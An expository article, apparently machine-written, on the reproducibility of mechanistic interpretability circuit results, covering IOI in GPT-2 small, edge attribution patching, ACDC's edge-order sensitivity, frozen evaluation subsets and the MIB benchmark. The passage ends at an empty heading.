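# Reproducibility of mechanistic interpretability results: fixed evaluation data, prompt order and component names

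## What a circuit result consists of and what it means to reproduce one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of this research studies *circuits*, which are small sets of connected parts that researchers think produce one behaviour of the network, such as making a verb agree with its subject. If a few dozen parts account for a behaviour, researchers can study it without examining the rest of the network. But two groups can look for the circuit behind the same behaviour in the same network and find different ones. A reader of both papers often can't tell whether the groups disagree about the network or just used different example sentences. To find out, the reader has to know exactly what went into each result.

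The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a small, early language model. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the *logit difference*. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and the logit difference here is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The model therefore performs the task reliably, and the remaining task is to find the parts of the model that produce this behaviour.

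### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It turns each word of the input into a vector and passes the vectors through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between word positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out a description of this process that circuit research has relied on since. Each position has one running vector, the *residual stream*. Every head and every MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. At any point, the stream is the sum of the original word vector and everything that earlier components have added.

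The input to a head in layer 9 is a sum, so it can be split into contributions from earlier components, such as a head in layer 0 or the MLP in layer 4. Each contribution is an *edge*, so every component has an edge to every later one, however many layers lie between them.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the number of edges in GPT-2 small as 32,491. This total is correct only if each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine where the head looks, and a value, which determines what it copies. With one input per head, the same model has 11,611 edges. Neither count is wrong, but they use different definitions of "edge".

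A model with more parameters can have a smaller graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports about 10,000 edges for Pythia-1b and about 81,000 for Pythia-410m, which has fewer than half as many parameters but more layers and heads. The top 1% of edges is therefore about 100 edges in Pythia-1b and about 810 in Pythia-410m.

Researchers can also use smaller units than heads and MLP layers, such as single neurons, or treat the same head at two word positions as two nodes. Wang and colleagues did the latter and left the MLP layers out of their search.

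### From a pair of sentences to a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the workflow that earlier circuit papers had followed by hand and automates the search for edges. Methods that rank edges by a score carry out this search in four steps.

**Clean and corrupt prompts.** The sentence about Mary and John is the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues make the corrupt prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". No name now occurs twice, so nothing in the prompt favors Mary over John, and the logit difference falls to about zero. Only one word differs between the prompts, so that word causes any difference inside the model between the two runs.

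The choice of corruption determines which components the search can find. A component that only carries the information "the first name is Mary" behaves the same in both runs, so the search can't find it with the Sally version. Wang and colleagues replaced all three names with unrelated ones, which would make the same component behave differently between the two runs.

The direct way to score an edge is activation patching. This means running the model on the clean sentence, but overwriting that edge's contribution with its value from the Sally sentence, and measuring how far the logit difference moves. If it drops from 3.5 to 2.9, say, the edge mattered. According to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, scoring every edge this way takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 sentence pairs, that comes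 to about 65 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean sentence $s$, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupt one, and $L$ is the loss, here minus the logit difference. The bracket measures how much the sender's output changes between John and Sally. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the receiver's input. One pass through the model on the corrupt sentence, plus one forward and one backward pass on the clean sentence, give the scores of all 32,491 edges at once.

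The weakness is that EAP takes the slope at one point and extrapolates in a straight line. If the loss happens to be flat at the clean sentence and steep a little further on, an edge that matters gets a score near zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, takes the slope at several points between the two sentences and averages:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

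Here $x$ and $x'$ are the word vectors of the clean and corrupt sentences. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, so the model runs on vectors in which the second subject is 20% John and 80% Sally, then 40% John, and so on up to pure John. The mixed vectors don't correspond to any English sentence. A variant blends activations inside the model instead of the input vectors. Méloux and colleagues test it as a separate method, so the name "EAP-IG" alone doesn't fully specify the computation.

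A score from one sentence pair describes only that pair, but researchers want the average over every sentence that would count as IOI. Nobody can compute that average, so they estimate it with the mean over a finite dataset $D$. Hanna and colleagues drew 1,000 sentences from the generator that Wang and colleagues wrote. Another team that uses the same generator will get a different 1,000 sentences unless someone has saved the first set.

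The simplest way to select a circuit's edges is to sort them by the absolute value of their average score and keep the top $n$. The absolute value matters because some components push against the right answer and are still part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found heads that do this reliably. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search instead, because it gave better circuits, and then deleted anything left disconnected, such as a head with no incoming edge. On a subject–verb agreement task, this pruning removed every edge from the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges and reduced the 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges.

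Conmy and colleagues' own algorithm, ACDC, starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output, without using a ranking. It deletes each edge whose removal shifts the model's output probabilities by less than a set threshold. Each deletion affects the next decision, and in one of their experiments the order in which ACDC visited the edges changed the outcome.

### The circuit as the output of a function

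Méloux and colleagues compress all this into one line:

$$C = \mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat{S}(e)\}, \Lambda\big)$$

$\hat{S}(e)$ is the average score of edge $e$ on the dataset $D$, $\Lambda$ denotes the settings (how many edges to keep, what threshold to use), and $\mathcal{A}$ is the selection procedure. The circuit $C$ is the output of this procedure. The model enters this expression only through the scores, which also depend on the sentences, the corruption and the estimator.

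The usual phrase, "the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small", names the model and loosely indicates the data, but leaves most of the inputs unstated. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, and it has 26 attention heads and no MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues present their circuits as lists of edges between heads and MLP layers, and single out the edge from the input to the first MLP as often crucial. Both are IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues' circuit could not have contained that edge, whatever the model does, because it has no MLP layers. Méloux and colleagues found that the circuit also changes with the sample of sentences, even when the procedure stays the same.

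A published result usually also describes what each part is for, which the formula doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues describe "name mover" heads that copy the remaining name to the output, and other heads that stop them from copying the repeated one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers reach such descriptions through rounds of guessing and testing, guided by intuition, and that papers usually show only the final version. A second team can recompute a list of edges from saved files, but not the guesses that led to the descriptions.

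### Scoring one circuit and comparing two

*Faithfulness* is the usual test of a single circuit. Run the model on the clean prompts, but let every edge outside the circuit carry its value from the corrupt prompt, and see how much of the behaviour survives. Hanna and colleagues normalise the outcome as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $b$ is the full model's score on the clean prompts, $b'$ its score on the corrupt ones, and $m$ the circuit's score (not the number of steps, as in EAP-IG). Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 on the John sentences and 0 on the Sally sentences, and the circuit manages 2.67. Its faithfulness is 0.75. The whole model scores 1 by construction and an empty circuit scores 0. A circuit can also go above 1, if it leaves out the heads that push against the right answer. That is no improvement: the aim is to match the model, and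 a circuit that beats it has lost something.

Wang and colleagues report that their circuit reaches 87% of the full model's performance. The EAP and EAP-IG circuits of Hanna and colleagues level off around 0.6 on the same task. The two figures are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with their average activation over many sentences, while Hanna and colleagues replaced edges with values from the corrupt partner. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

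Different circuits can have similarly high faithfulness. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit that lacked several groups of heads, and it was about as faithful to the full model as their 26-head circuit. Two laboratories can both report high faithfulness for different sets of components, so they need a second measure that compares the sets.

That measure is normally the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in either:

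$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If two laboratories each publish a circuit of ten edges, with eight in common, there are twelve distinct edges in all and the index is 8/12, or 0.67. With five in common, it is 5/15, or 0.33. The index falls by half between these cases, while the share of common edges falls from 80% to 50%. An index of 0.67 also looks worse than "eight out of ten", although both describe the same overlap.

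The index also depends on circuit size. If the second laboratory keeps twenty edges, including all ten of the first laboratory's, the index is 0.5, even though the second laboratory found every edge the first one did.

A moderate Jaccard index is weak evidence about whether two circuits do the same job. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a country from its capital with the circuit for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"). The component overlap was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index is symmetric, so it can't capture this difference. It also weights crucial and marginal edges equally.

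### Repeating, reproducing, replicating

"Reproducible" can refer to at least three different aims, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) separates in *Artifact Review and Badging*. *Repeating* means that researchers can get their own result again. *Reproducing* means that an independent group gets it using the original authors' materials, and *replicating* means that an independent group gets it using materials it developed itself. ACM swapped the meanings of the last two terms to match other sciences, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains, so a computing paper from before 2020 that claims a "replication" may mean a reproduction.

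The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes a slightly different distinction. It uses "reproducibility" when the data and code are the same and "replicability" when the data are newly collected. For circuits, it makes sense to count using either new prompts or newly written code as replication, since each changes an input to the function above.

A team that repeats its own run gives that function the same model, sentences, scoring method and settings, and should get the same $C$. A team that reproduces someone else's run does the same but has to get those inputs from the other team, which is harder than it sounds. Seth and colleagues complain that each paper's discovery method comes in its own repository, and that the file formats are incompatible.

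Saved evaluation subsets, a recorded prompt order and stable component names can make a circuit result repeatable and reproducible, provided the model weights, settings and software also match. If a rerun with the same inputs produces a different circuit, either something went wrong or the hardware rounds differently, and researchers can look for the cause. Stable names let a second team check the circuit edge by edge.

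Good records can't guarantee replication, because new sentences give new scores, which can produce a different circuit even if nobody made a mistake. A shared dataset can hide this problem. If every laboratory runs the same procedure on the same hundred sentences, they will all find the same circuit, including any edges that are there only because of a quirk in those sentences. Good records do help a second team trace a disagreement. The team can run its own code on the old sentences, then the old code on its new sentences, and see which of the two changes altered the circuit.

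## Choosing and freezing the evaluation subset

Researchers rarely score a circuit on every prompt they have, because each method and circuit size needs its own run. From a pool of 10,000 pairs of IOI sentences, a team might pick 1,000 as its evaluation subset. A second team needs the same 1,000 pairs to check the score, but can't identify them if the paper gives only the dataset's name and the number of prompts.

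### Four ways to pick 1,000 prompts

The simplest way to choose a subset is to take the first 1,000 rows of the file. Anyone can repeat this as long as the file keeps its order, but the rows at the top may not be typical. If a script writes arithmetic questions by running through every pair of numbers from 1 to 99, the first 1,000 rows contain only sums whose first number is 11 or less.

A seeded random draw avoids that problem. The seed is the random number generator's starting value, and the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. However, the rows those numbers select usually depend on the size of the pool. Suppose a team draws 1,000 prompts from a pool of 10,000, then adds 100 prompts to the pool and draws again with the same seed. With many sampling routines, the second draw is unrelated to the first. Each of the original 1,000 prompts then has a 1,000 in 10,100 chance of being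 selected again, so only about 99 remain. Other routines keep most of the old selection when the pool grows slightly. Recording "seed 42" is therefore incomplete without the library, its version and the exact pool.

A stored list of prompt IDs doesn't have this weakness, provided each ID belongs permanently to one prompt. Row numbers make bad IDs because if someone inserts a row at the top of the file, every number in the list points to the wrong prompt, and the code still runs without an error. Saving the text too is safer, and 1,000 pairs of IOI sentences take up only about 160 kilobytes.

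The last way is to select by hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a very large number. The same text gives the same number on every computer, and changing one letter gives an unrelated number. The team hashes every prompt in the pool and keeps the 1,000 with the smallest hashes. The selection resembles a random draw, but each prompt's hash depends only on its own text.

When the pool grows from 10,000 to 10,100 prompts, the old prompts keep their hashes. A new prompt enters the subset only if its hash is among the 1,000 smallest, so on average 100 × 1,000/10,100, or 9.9, of the new prompts enter and replace as many old ones. With ten replaced, the Jaccard index between the old and new subsets is 990/1,010, or 0.98. For two unrelated random draws, it is about 99/1,901, or 0.05.

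| Way of selecting 1,000 prompts | Prompts replaced when 100 join the end of the file | Prompts replaced when someone shuffles the file |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 rows | 0 | about 900 |
| Seeded random draw | up to about 900 | about 900 |
| Stored list of IDs | 0 | 0, unless the IDs are row numbers |
| 1,000 smallest hashes | about 10 | 0 |

The stored list does best in this table, and it is all a team needs if it only wants to freeze one subset. Hashing helps when the pool is still growing or when someone has to rebuild a lost list. The two methods work well together if the team selects the subset by hash and then saves the list and the text.

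A trailing space changes a prompt's hash, so the team has to fix the exact characters before hashing. Python's built-in `hash` function won't work, because by default it gives the same string a different value in each new session. Duplicate prompts have the same hash and enter the subset together, so the team should remove duplicates beforehand.

### How the subset changes without anyone noticing

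All four ways assume that the prompts themselves stay the same. They often don't.

**Dataset revisions.** Many datasets are hosted on Hugging Face, a site where the owner can replace a file and keep its name. For example, danaarad's *ioi_dataset* has seven recorded changes, the latest of which replaced the training, development and test files to change the format of the corrupt prompts. The current data files in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's *arc_challenge*, a set of science questions, date from about two months after the dataset's first entry. A script that loads either dataset by name gets the version that is current when it runs. Hugging Face gives each version an identifier, such as 4e75f07, and a script that requests a version by its identifier will keep getting the same files.

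The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) ranks circuit-discovery methods on shared prompts. Its IOI sentences come from lists of 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and each list is divided among the four parts of the dataset. If each part got a quarter of every list, each could produce roughly 100 million different sentences, and two unseeded runs of 10,000 sentences would have about one in common. A seed only helps while the word lists stay the same, because removing one name can change every later draw. Some of the words came from ChatGPT, so nobody could rebuild the lists from the paper's description.

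The same paper describes generating 10,000 IOI examples for each part of the dataset, but its table of sizes lists 1,000 for each of the two test sets. If the benchmark scores circuits on 1,000 of the 10,000 generated examples, a team that starts from the full file has to find out which 1,000.

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model takes as input. Patching works position by position, so the clean and corrupt prompts need the same number of tokens. If "John" is one token and the replacement name is two, the positions no longer line up, and the code may drop the pair. Two models can then end up with different subsets of the same file. Mueller and colleagues checked that every name is a single token in all their models. They couldn't do this for numbers, because Llama's tokenizer encodes an answer like 91 as one token while Qwen's and Gemma's split it into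 two, so they left Qwen and Gemma out of the arithmetic comparison. Seth and colleagues make pairing and alignment an explicit step in their toolkit. Any team's code should save a list of the pairs it dropped.

Many researchers keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, since the circuit is supposed to explain how the model succeeds. Mueller and colleagues do this in one of MIB's two tracks, which tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. They drop an example if the model fails on the original prompt or on any of the altered versions used with it.

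This filter makes the subset depend on the model. On MIB's public IOI test prompts, GPT-2 small produces the right name 92% of the time and Llama-3.1 8B 71%. Out of 1,000 prompts, the filter would keep 920 for GPT-2 and 710 for Llama, and the two sets would share between 630 and 710. The subset also depends on how the team defines a correct answer. Here, an answer counted as correct only if the right name was the model's first choice among all possible tokens. When the models only had to choose between the listed answers, both scored 100%, so a filter based on that test would remove no prompts.

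Numerical precision can change the subset too. Models run with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, which round differently. If the two highest logits are almost equal, rounding can swap them, so the same prompt may pass on one machine and fail on another. A team should therefore select its prompts, filter them once, and save the list of prompts that pass, together with the model version, the precision and the definition of a correct answer. A second team can then use that list even if its own filter would give different results for a few prompts.

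### Keeping discovery and evaluation apart

Scoring a circuit on the same prompts used to find it gives a score that is too high. Suppose 32,000 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small do nothing for the task, and their average scores on the discovery prompts differ from zero only by random noise. With that many edges, the highest of these averages will be about four standard errors above zero, which is enough to make that edge look important. Its expected contribution on new prompts is zero, so only new prompts can expose the mistake.

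Two different sentences can still be too similar to put on opposite sides of a split. If the sentence about Mary and John is repeated with "a book" instead of "a drink", a quirk of the names or the template would affect both prompts. Mueller and colleagues therefore made the parts of their IOI dataset disjoint at the level of templates and words, so that a name in the training prompts never appears in the test prompts. A team can get a similar separation by hashing the names or the template instead of the whole sentence, and using the hash to assign each prompt to a side.

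### MIB as a worked example

MIB covers four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. MCQA prompts contain the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the task tests whether the model can handle the multiple-choice format rather than what it knows.

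Each task has a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning the method, a public test set for quick checks, and a private test set that only the organizers can see. The last column below is the standard error of an accuracy near 50% on one test set, computed as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ with $p = 0.5$.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test | Standard error (points) |
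|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 |
| ARC (Easy) | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 | 1.5 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 | 2.1 |

With 50 questions, a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 36% to 64%. Gemma and Qwen answer all 50 public MCQA questions correctly, but a model that fails on 5% of such questions would still answer all 50 correctly about one time in thirteen. MIB would need 2,500 questions to bring the standard error at 50% accuracy down to one percentage point.

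Testing two methods on the same frozen subset makes the comparison between them more precise, as well as easier to reproduce. If each method has its own 50 questions, the standard error of the difference is 10 points. If both use the same 50 and disagree on only five, it is about 4.5 points, because the questions on which they agree cancel out.

MIB also freezes the corrupt prompts, which it calls counterfactuals. Each IOI prompt has eight, and the circuit track always uses the same kind as the Sally sentence. Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task, so a list of clean prompts alone would not fully specify it.

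**Two scores.** Mueller and colleagues think that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want the components that help the model do the task. Others want every component that has a strong effect, including those that push against the right answer. MIB has a score for each aim, and both combine many circuit sizes, so that a method can't win just because its authors picked a favorable size. With $f(C_k)$ for the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, the scores are

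$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. Like faithfulness at a single size, it can exceed 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so its best value is 0. MIB approximates the curve by measuring $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joining the points with straight lines.

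Randomly chosen edges score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD for GPT-2 small. These scores would result if random circuits had zero faithfulness at any size up to 50% of the edges, and faithfulness then rose linearly to 1 at 100%, because the area under that curve is 0.25. Half of the weight in each score is on circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and only a tenth is on circuits with less than 10%. Published circuits usually have less than 10% of the edges, so a good CMD is weaker evidence about a small circuit than it may appear.

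### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), teams could prototype on the public data and submit to the leaderboard up to twice a week, and the organizers scored the submissions on the private test set. Teams submitted either a score for each component or edge, or nine circuits of specified sizes. The call went out on 14 May, and results were due by 1 August.

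*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues tested whether combining existing methods beats using one (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025). Their strongest version averages the edge scores of four methods and reached the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 2.43. A team led by Nikankin removed edges whose scores change sign between resamples of the prompts, and did especially well on CMD. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric.

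The common data revealed a weakness in Brunello and colleagues' method that a paper testing only GPT-2 would have missed. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method has a CMD of 0.02, level with the best of the other entries. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random edges, while EAP-IG gets 0.02. The GPT-2 results hardly distinguish the methods, since plain EAP and every entry have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 there.

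Two of the three teams in the competition submitted results for only three of the eleven combinations of task and model. According to the table captions, all scores come from the private test set, but the rows for older methods match the main results in the MIB paper, which has separate tables for the private set. This can change which method ranks higher. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, for example, Nikankin's team has a CPR of 1.71, which is above the 1.63 listed for EAP-IG but below the 1.73 that the MIB paper reports for EAP-IG on the private set. Mondorf and colleagues' best score of 1.88 is higher than both EAP-IG figures. Even in a benchmark designed around fixed data, each score needs a label with the exact split it came from.

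Arad and colleagues kept the leaderboard open for submissions after the competition. It's unclear how much the ranking has changed since. The software behind it has also changed. In August 2025, the history of mib-bench's *leaderboard* included a recent fix for ARC submissions. Anyone who cites a leaderboard position should give the date and, if possible, save a copy of the table.

### Does a frozen subset invite overfitting?

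If everyone uses the same prompts for years, methods may improve only on those prompts. This can happen without cheating, because researchers try several versions of a method and publish the one that scores best, and part of its lead is luck. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the risk and chose MCQA and ARC partly because circuit researchers had not studied them.

The benchmark's main safeguard against methods being tuned to its test prompts is a private test set, whose IOI prompts use names and objects that don't occur in the public ones. In the first results, EAP-IG had the same CMD, to two decimal places, on the public and private IOI prompts in all four models. On ARC (Challenge) in Llama, however, its CPR fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private set, while its CMD stayed at 0.22. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation for such a large drop in one score and none in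 the other. Nobody had yet tuned these baseline methods against the benchmark, so the agreement on IOI can't show how well the private set will guard against overfitting after years of competition.

Each score from a private set also reveals a little about the set's contents. At two submissions a week, a team could make about 22 during the competition. If 22 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would, on average, be about 1.9 standard errors above the true accuracy. For an accuracy near 50%, that is 3 points with 1,000 prompts and more than 13 points with 50. Real versions of one method make similar errors on the same prompts, so the true effect is smaller, but the limit on submissions matters most for MCQA.

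The private set can't help with overfitting to the task itself. In its IOI prompts, the model still has to predict which of two people receives something, with the same kind of corruption and the same metric. A method could become excellent at this task and poor at everything else, and the private score wouldn't show it. Secrecy also makes the results harder to reproduce, because outsiders can't rerun the evaluation or see whether the prompts have changed. The organizers could partly fix this by publishing a hash of the private file, which would let anyone confirm later that the file hasn't changed without revealing its contents.

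The objection is therefore serious for ranking methods, and a private set answers only part of it. It matters much less when a second team only wants to check a published circuit, because that team needs the original prompts, however often others have used them. A laboratory without a private server can prepare for both cases by publishing the 1,000 prompts with the smallest hashes for everyday use and setting aside the next 1,000 in the same order, to score once, when the method is final.

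## Fixing the order of prompts, pairs and batches

Prompt order can change the circuit that EAP or EAP-IG finds, even after a team has frozen its 1,000 prompts. Both methods rank edges by their average score across prompts, which in exact arithmetic is the same in any order. But some other steps in a discovery script depend on where a prompt sits in the list, and rounding makes even the average depend slightly on order.

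### Cutting, pairing and batching

Many scripts load a file of prompts, shuffle it and keep the first 1,000. If the file is much larger than that, each new shuffle selects mostly different prompts. A script that keeps the first 1,000 before shuffling uses the same prompts in every run. The phrase "1,000 shuffled prompts" describes both methods, but a saved list of the chosen prompts removes the ambiguity.

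Scores can also depend on which prompts come last. Scripts feed prompts to the model in batches, and 1,000 prompts in batches of 64 make 15 full batches and one of 40. Some data loaders drop an incomplete last batch, which leaves the last 40 prompts out of the score. Other scripts average the scores within each batch and then average the 16 results, which gives each of the last 40 prompts 1.6 times the weight of each earlier prompt. A batch size that divides the number of prompts evenly, such as 50, avoids both problems.

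Pairing errors are more serious. Scripts often keep the clean and corrupt prompts in two lists and match them by row. If someone shuffles or filters only one list, the code still runs, but the sentence about Mary and John takes its replacement activations from a sentence about other people in a different place. This ruins the experiment for the "Sally" corruption, because the paired prompts should differ by only one word. The damage is smaller for the corruption with three unrelated names, which keeps the clean prompt's template (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). Swapping two corrupt prompts from the same template only exchanges one random set of names for another. Swapping across templates is worse, because the words no longer line up.

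For plain EAP, it's possible to work out what the pairing contributes. Write $z_i$ and $z'_i$ for the sender's output on the clean and corrupt prompts of pair $i$, and $g_i$ for the gradient on the clean prompt. If a shuffle $\sigma$ gives clean prompt $i$ the corrupt partner $\sigma(i)$, the edge's average score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(z'_{\sigma(i)} - z_i\big)^\top g_i$$

Only the part with $z'_{\sigma(i)}$ depends on the shuffle. Averaged over all possible shuffles, that part equals $\bar z'^\top \bar g$, where the bars denote means over the dataset. EAP would give exactly the same term if the team replaced each activation with its mean over the corrupt prompts, which requires all prompts to have the same length. So a team that scrambles its pairs has unknowingly run a noisy version of mean ablation. Adding more prompts reduces the noise but doesn't recover the original experiment.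 EAP-IG has no such formula because its gradients also depend on the corrupt partner.

Some experiments make corrupt prompts by shuffling the clean ones. Conmy and colleagues did this when they tested ACDC on two tiny transformers with known algorithms, one of which reverses a list. Their shuffle left no prompt in its original place. If it had, the ablation would have replaced that prompt's activations with themselves. Two such random orders pair only about one prompt with the same corrupt prompt, however many prompts there are, so a second team needs the actual order to repeat the run.

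The easiest protection is to store each pair as one record with one ID, and to shuffle the records rather than the lists.

Mean ablation brings in the batches themselves. As Miller and colleagues explain, replacing an activation with its mean deletes the information that varies across the prompts and keeps what they have in common. They list the size of the dataset behind the mean as one more choice the researcher has to make. A script that computes a new mean for each batch makes that choice by accident. Let $a_i$ be an activation on clean prompt $i$, $\mu$ its mean over the whole dataset, and $B$ the batch size. On average over random batches, the ablation shifts the activation by

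$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right)(\mu - a_i)$$

instead of $\mu - a_i$, because prompt $i$ is itself one of the $B$ prompts in the mean. With ten prompts per batch, the ablation is 10% too weak. With one prompt per batch, it does nothing at all, and every component looks unimportant.

The order of the prompts then determines which ones share a mean. If the file lists all the sentences from one template before the next, most batches contain a single template, and the mean keeps everything specific to it. After a shuffle, the mean keeps only what the templates share, so heads that track the template now seem to matter. A team can avoid this by computing the means once over a stored set of prompts and saving them.

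### The order in which ACDC tests edges

ACDC depends on a different kind of order, that of the edges. At each component $v$ on its way back from the output, it goes through the earlier components $w$ that feed into $v$ and removes the edge from $w$ to $v$ if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph, $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge, and $\tau$ is the threshold. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. Because $H$ shrinks during the search, ACDC may test an edge against a different graph if it reaches that edge later.

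Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which the order that ACDC tests two edges is all that determines which one it keeps. Two heads feed an MLP that computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output is 1 if either head outputs 1, so this is an OR gate. Suppose both heads output 1. When ACDC sets the first head's contribution to zero, the output stays at 1, so ACDC removes that edge. When it then does the same to the second head, the output falls to 0, so it keeps that edge. If ACDC had started with the second head, it would have kept the first one instead. Both inputs belong in the circuit, but ACDC finds only one of them.

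Conmy and colleagues call the order in which ACDC goes through a model's components a hyperparameter, a setting that the user chooses. They normally went from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. The exception was induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". There, in a model with two layers of eight heads, they got better results by going through the heads in increasing order. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which adapts ACDC's code, also notes that the order significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits, but gives no figures.

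*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for several runs of ACDC on IOI in GPT-2. The runs used the same threshold and differed only in the order of the heads within each layer.

| Ablation | Edges per circuit (average) | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from corrupt prompts | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
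| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

With corrupt values, only about half of an average circuit's edges appear under every ordering. With zero ablation, the share is about 14%, and the circuits together cover more than a fifth of all the edges in the model. These figures depend on the number of runs, since each extra run can only shrink the set of shared edges and enlarge the combined set, so they can't be compared with a Jaccard index between two circuits.

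Chen and colleagues argue that head numbers are arbitrary, so a result that depends on them can't be the one true circuit. They conclude that the model has many different circuits for the same task. Their ACDC results also fit a more modest explanation. If GPT-2 contains many OR gates, it could have one large redundant mechanism, and ACDC would keep a different half of it each time the heads are reordered. The reordering experiment can't tell these explanations apart. Either way, a single ACDC circuit shouldn't be read as a complete list of the edges that matter.

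Descriptions of ACDC's default order also conflict. Chen and colleagues describe it as increasing head number, but Conmy and colleagues describe the opposite, except for induction. Perhaps the released code differs from the paper. If another team writes "default order" in its paper, readers won't know which order it used, so the team should save the actual sequence of edges.

Choosing the order that gives the best circuit is a form of tuning, and a layer of 12 heads has 479 million possible orders. It is fairer to run ACDC with, say, ten random orders and publish how many runs kept each edge. Seth and colleagues report that ACDC needs one forward pass per candidate edge, so ten orders on the 32,491-edge graph need about 325,000 passes over the prompts. If that's too much, one extra run with the heads in reverse order gives some idea of how much the order affects the circuit.

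### Worked examples inside a prompt

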